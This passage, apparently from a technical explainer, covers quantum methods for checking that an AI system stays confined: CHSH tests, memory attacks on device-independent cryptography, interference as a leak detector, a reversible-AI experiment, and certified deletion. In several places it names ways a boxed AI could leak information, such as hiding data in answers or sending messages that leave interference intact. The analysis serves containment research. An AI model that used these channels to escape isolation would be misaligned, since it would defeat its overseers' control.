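| 2.8 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 2.83 (the maximum) | 0.50 | 1 |

The last column is −log2 of the guessing chance. At S = 2.5, a thousand independent answers contain about 270 bits that an outsider cannot guess, and the users can hash the answers into a shorter secret key. The bound holds even if the outsider built the devices and has unlimited computing power.

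This is strong evidence because devices with prepared answers would very probably fail the test. The test is equivalent to a game that such devices win at most 75% of the time, whereas S = 2.5 corresponds to winning 81.25%. Over 10,000 rounds, they would have less than a 1 in 10^33 chance of reaching that score by luck.

Devices that exchange messages during a round can cheat and even reach S = 4. The users must therefore prevent the devices from communicating, either by shielding them or by placing them far enough apart and timing the answers. The test covers only the privacy of these random answers, so if the same device runs a language model, a high S is no evidence about where the model's output went.

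### What happens after the test

A secret key has to stay secret after the devices have produced it. *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* (Barrett, Colbeck and Kent, 2012) describes the standard scenario, in which each user has a secure laboratory and nothing passes in or out except what the protocol allows. "Device-independent" means that the users need not trust the devices' internal workings, but they still have to trust the laboratory's isolation.

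Barrett and colleagues object that even perfect walls may not be enough if users reuse the devices. A malicious device can store its earlier outputs and leak them through information that users must make public in later runs. Similarly, the service in Lampson's confinement problem has to return answers and can hide information in them.

Users can destroy their devices after one use or lock them away permanently, but Barrett and colleagues call this costly and often impractical. They propose partial defences, such as encrypting more of the public discussion and dividing the work among several isolated devices. They see no complete defence for someone who uses the same device to share keys with several people, because one of them may be dishonest. Their objection does not apply to ordinary quantum key distribution, where the users trust their devices.

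*Quantum Complementarity Approach to Device-Independent Security* (2021) still treated a complete solution as an open question, and noted that experiments rely on physical shielding to justify the assumption that nothing leaks. It also mentioned an alternative in which the adversary fully controls the untrusted measuring device, so the device never has a secret to leak, but the users have to trust their own quantum sources. According to *The future of secure communications* (2025), the strictest definition of security still requires many separate devices for each run.

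A high S is therefore good evidence that the outputs were private when the devices produced them. Whether they stayed private depends on how well the laboratory was isolated.

### Interference as a leak detector

A quantum computer can provide more direct evidence about leaks. Its qubits can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. A standard operation, the Hadamard gate, turns a 0 into an equal superposition, and a second Hadamard gate turns that back into 0. The qubit returns to 0 because of interference. The two parts of the superposition each contribute to the result 1, and their contributions cancel.

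If anything in the surroundings records the qubit's value between the two steps, the cancellation fails and the result is 1 half the time, even if nobody reads the record. A stray photon that left in a different direction for 0 than for 1 would be enough.

The record may also be partial. Let *v* measure how similar the surroundings are in the two cases, from 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable to 1 if they are identical. Then

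chance of getting 0 back = (1 + *v*)/2,

best chance of guessing the value from the surroundings = (1 + √(1 − *v*²))/2.

| *v* | Chance of getting 0 back | Best chance of guessing the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99.995% | 50.7% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 72% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |

"Surroundings" here includes heat, radio waves, vibration and everything else outside the qubit. A verifier who sees strong interference can therefore put an upper limit on the total leakage through all channels without listing them. No test of a shielded room can do this. The interference has to be very strong, since a 95% success rate still allows a good deal of leakage. Weak interference may only mean that the machine is faulty.

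The verifier must also control the test, because a dishonest machine with a description of the state it must return could keep the original qubit and return a newly prepared one. The verifier can guard against this by starting with an entangled pair and sending the machine only one of the qubits. A substitute for that qubit would not have the right correlations with the one the verifier kept.

This is presumably why Christiano suggested, in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, handling a box's secret key on a quantum computer, though he gave no details. The advantage is limited because the surroundings can copy a key made of definite 0s and 1s without disturbing it, so interference gives evidence only about values in superposition. The owner also needs a definite answer at the end, and the equipment that displays the answer can leak it by ordinary means.

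### An AI whose run can be reversed

Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, describe an experiment that would need this kind of isolation for a whole AI system. Their purpose is to test assumptions about reality, including the assumption that the thoughts of any being with human-level abilities are as real as one's own. The experiment requires a human-level AI, which they call QUALL-E, running on a large and fast quantum computer. Each round goes as follows:

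1. A source sends one qubit of an entangled pair to QUALL-E and the other to Bob, who is about a light-second away.
2. QUALL-E observes the qubit, thinks about the result and sends Alice a message about it. This takes about a second.
3. Alice either reads the message or returns it unread. If she returns it, she has the computer run the whole computation backwards, which takes another second.
4. After a reversal, Alice receives the original qubit and measures it in a different way.

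During those two seconds, QUALL-E must not communicate anything else to anyone, because the reversal would fail if any record of the observation escaped. If quantum theory holds for a system this large, Alice's and Bob's results should violate a limit similar to the one in the CHSH test. A violation would also be evidence that knowledge of the observation had stayed inside the computer.

Violating such a limit would not show that the isolation was perfect. In an earlier experiment, in which the path of a single photon served as the observer, the results violated one of these limits despite roughly 20% noise.

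A more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the AI's work is that the evidence comes from rounds in which Alice erases both the message and QUALL-E's memory of the observation. If she reads the message, she creates a record and can no longer reverse the run. Interference therefore supports a claim of isolation only for information that nobody keeps.

A program could also send out a message without weakening the interference, as long as the message would be the same whether the qubit was 0 or 1. Wiseman and colleagues discuss one such message, from a 1985 proposal by the physicist David Deutsch, which would report only that the observer had seen a definite result. In the same way, an AI could in principle reveal anything it knew before the round began.

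Experts disagree about whether the full experiment is realistic. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA study that discusses Rieffel's work on the experiment, considers the technology feasible within decades. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) considers it science fiction for the foreseeable future. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, argues that the theorem needs stronger assumptions, but this objection concerns the theorem's philosophical conclusions, not the need for isolation.

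Researchers have started with much simpler observers. Laux (2026) reports in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* that small circuits with some functions of an AI agent all violated the limit when run on an IBM quantum computer. These circuits are far smaller than a language model, so the experiment tests the principle but does not yet provide a way to check an AI system's isolation.

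### Certified deletion

The owner of a cryptographic box cannot check that the evaluator has destroyed the encrypted program, because it is an ordinary file and the evaluator may have kept a copy. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) rely on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Their scheme lets a recipient prove that they have deleted an encrypted message and can't read it, even if they later get the key.

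Each qubit in the scheme stores a random bit in one of two forms. In the value form, the qubit is a definite 0 or 1. In the phase form, it is one of two superpositions. A measurement that matches the form reveals the bit, while the other measurement gives a random result and destroys the bit.

1. The sender prepares a string of qubits in a random mixture of the two forms and keeps the pattern secret.
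2. The sender hashes the bits in the value form, uses the hash and another random string to disguise the message, and sends the recipient the disguised message with the qubits.
3. To delete the message, the recipient makes a phase measurement on every qubit and reports the results. This destroys the bits in the value form, which anyone would need to recover the message.
4. The sender checks the reported results for the qubits that were in the phase form.

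A recipient who makes value measurements instead, to keep the message, must guess the results that the sender will check. With 100 such qubits and no errors allowed, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 2^100. The full proof uses a form of the uncertainty principle, in which the uncertainties about the two types of result total at least *n* bits for *n* qubits. Someone who can report one type accurately must therefore know little about the other.

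A cryptographic box would need homomorphic encryption with this property. Broadbent and Islam left that to later work, and *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes a construction by Khurana and Bartusek that provides it. After a successful deletion, the data stay hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power. The hardness assumption therefore only has to hold until the deletion, and breaking it years later would not expose the program.

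*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) points out that in the original scheme, only someone with a secret key can check the deletion certificate. This is enough for an owner who distrusts the evaluator, but a foreign inspector would have to get the key from the owner and trust that it was the right one. The certificate also covers only the deleted ciphertext, not other copies of the program or anything that someone with the key decrypted before the deletion.

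Unclonable encryption stops an eavesdropper from splitting a ciphertext into two readable copies. In July 2026, two teams using the same AI model independently proved, about three hours apart, that an efficient scheme for it can be secure without any hardness assumption. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes the result, which covers a single bit sent once.

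Broadbent and Islam's scheme requires honest users only to prepare and measure single qubits, which was already possible when they published it. Using it for an AI model would be far harder because the scheme needs at least one qubit for every bit of the message. The 16 gigabytes of Llama-3-8B would take at least 128 billion qubits, which the recipient would have to store undisturbed until the deletion. As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated certified deletion near that scale.
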